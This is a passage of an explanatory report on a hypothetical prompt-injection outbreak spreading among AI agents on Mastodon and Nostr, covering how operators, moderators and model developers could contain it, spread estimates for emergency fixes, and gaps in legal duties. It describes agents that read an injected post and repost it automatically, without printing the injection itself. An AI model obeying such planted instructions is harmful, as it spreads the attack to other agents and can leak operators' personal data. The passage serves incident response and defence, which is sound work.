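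If they knew about the injection, operators could switch off their agents, administrators could suspend accounts on their own servers, and the model's developer could block requests containing the known text. The block would miss reworded copies, but it could take effect long before a newly trained model was ready.

By 6 a.m. on the first night, the 511 copies would be easier to notice. Moderators could start a shared list of affected servers, as they did in October 2024, but they would have to describe the injection without posting a working copy where agents could read it.

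They would also need to find out which models were affected, since a Mastodon post doesn't show that. The quickest way might be to ask the operators of a few infected agents. A label with the operator's contact details and the agent's model could save time, even if it had not prevented the outbreak.

Suppose a developer's emergency fix reduces R from 2 to 0.8. If it takes effect at 6 a.m., the 256 newest copies lead to about 1,000 more before the outbreak ends, for a total of roughly 1,500. If it takes effect at 8 a.m., the total is about 24,600, or 16 times as many, provided there are that many agents to infect.

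Later on the first day, as more administrators woke up, they could delete copies, suspend infected accounts and warn the administrators of other servers. Those running the largest servers could protect the most readers, and hosting companies could reach customers who ignored warnings. The developers of agent software could release an update that stopped automatic posting. Operators could pause their agents and then clean the saved notes.

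Much of this work would continue into a second day or beyond, as it did during the October 2024 spam wave. Operators may be slower to update agents than servers, because an agent can keep working without its operator logging in.

The ActivityPub standard doesn't require administrators to answer warnings from other servers, and a Nostr relay's owner can choose to keep an injected post. IFTAS can only ask administrators for help. Model developers have no general obligation to the networks where other people's agents post. The European Union's rules on serious incidents may require some developers to report the outbreak to a regulator, but the deadline would probably fall after this outbreak had ended.

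Operators have the clearest responsibility, since the agents act on their behalf. Some may also have legal duties, depending on the country and on what the injection did, such as leaking personal data. But operators can meet those duties only after they learn about the injection. Someone who set up an agent and then forgot about it may not see a warning sent to the agent's account, because the agent reads the messages.
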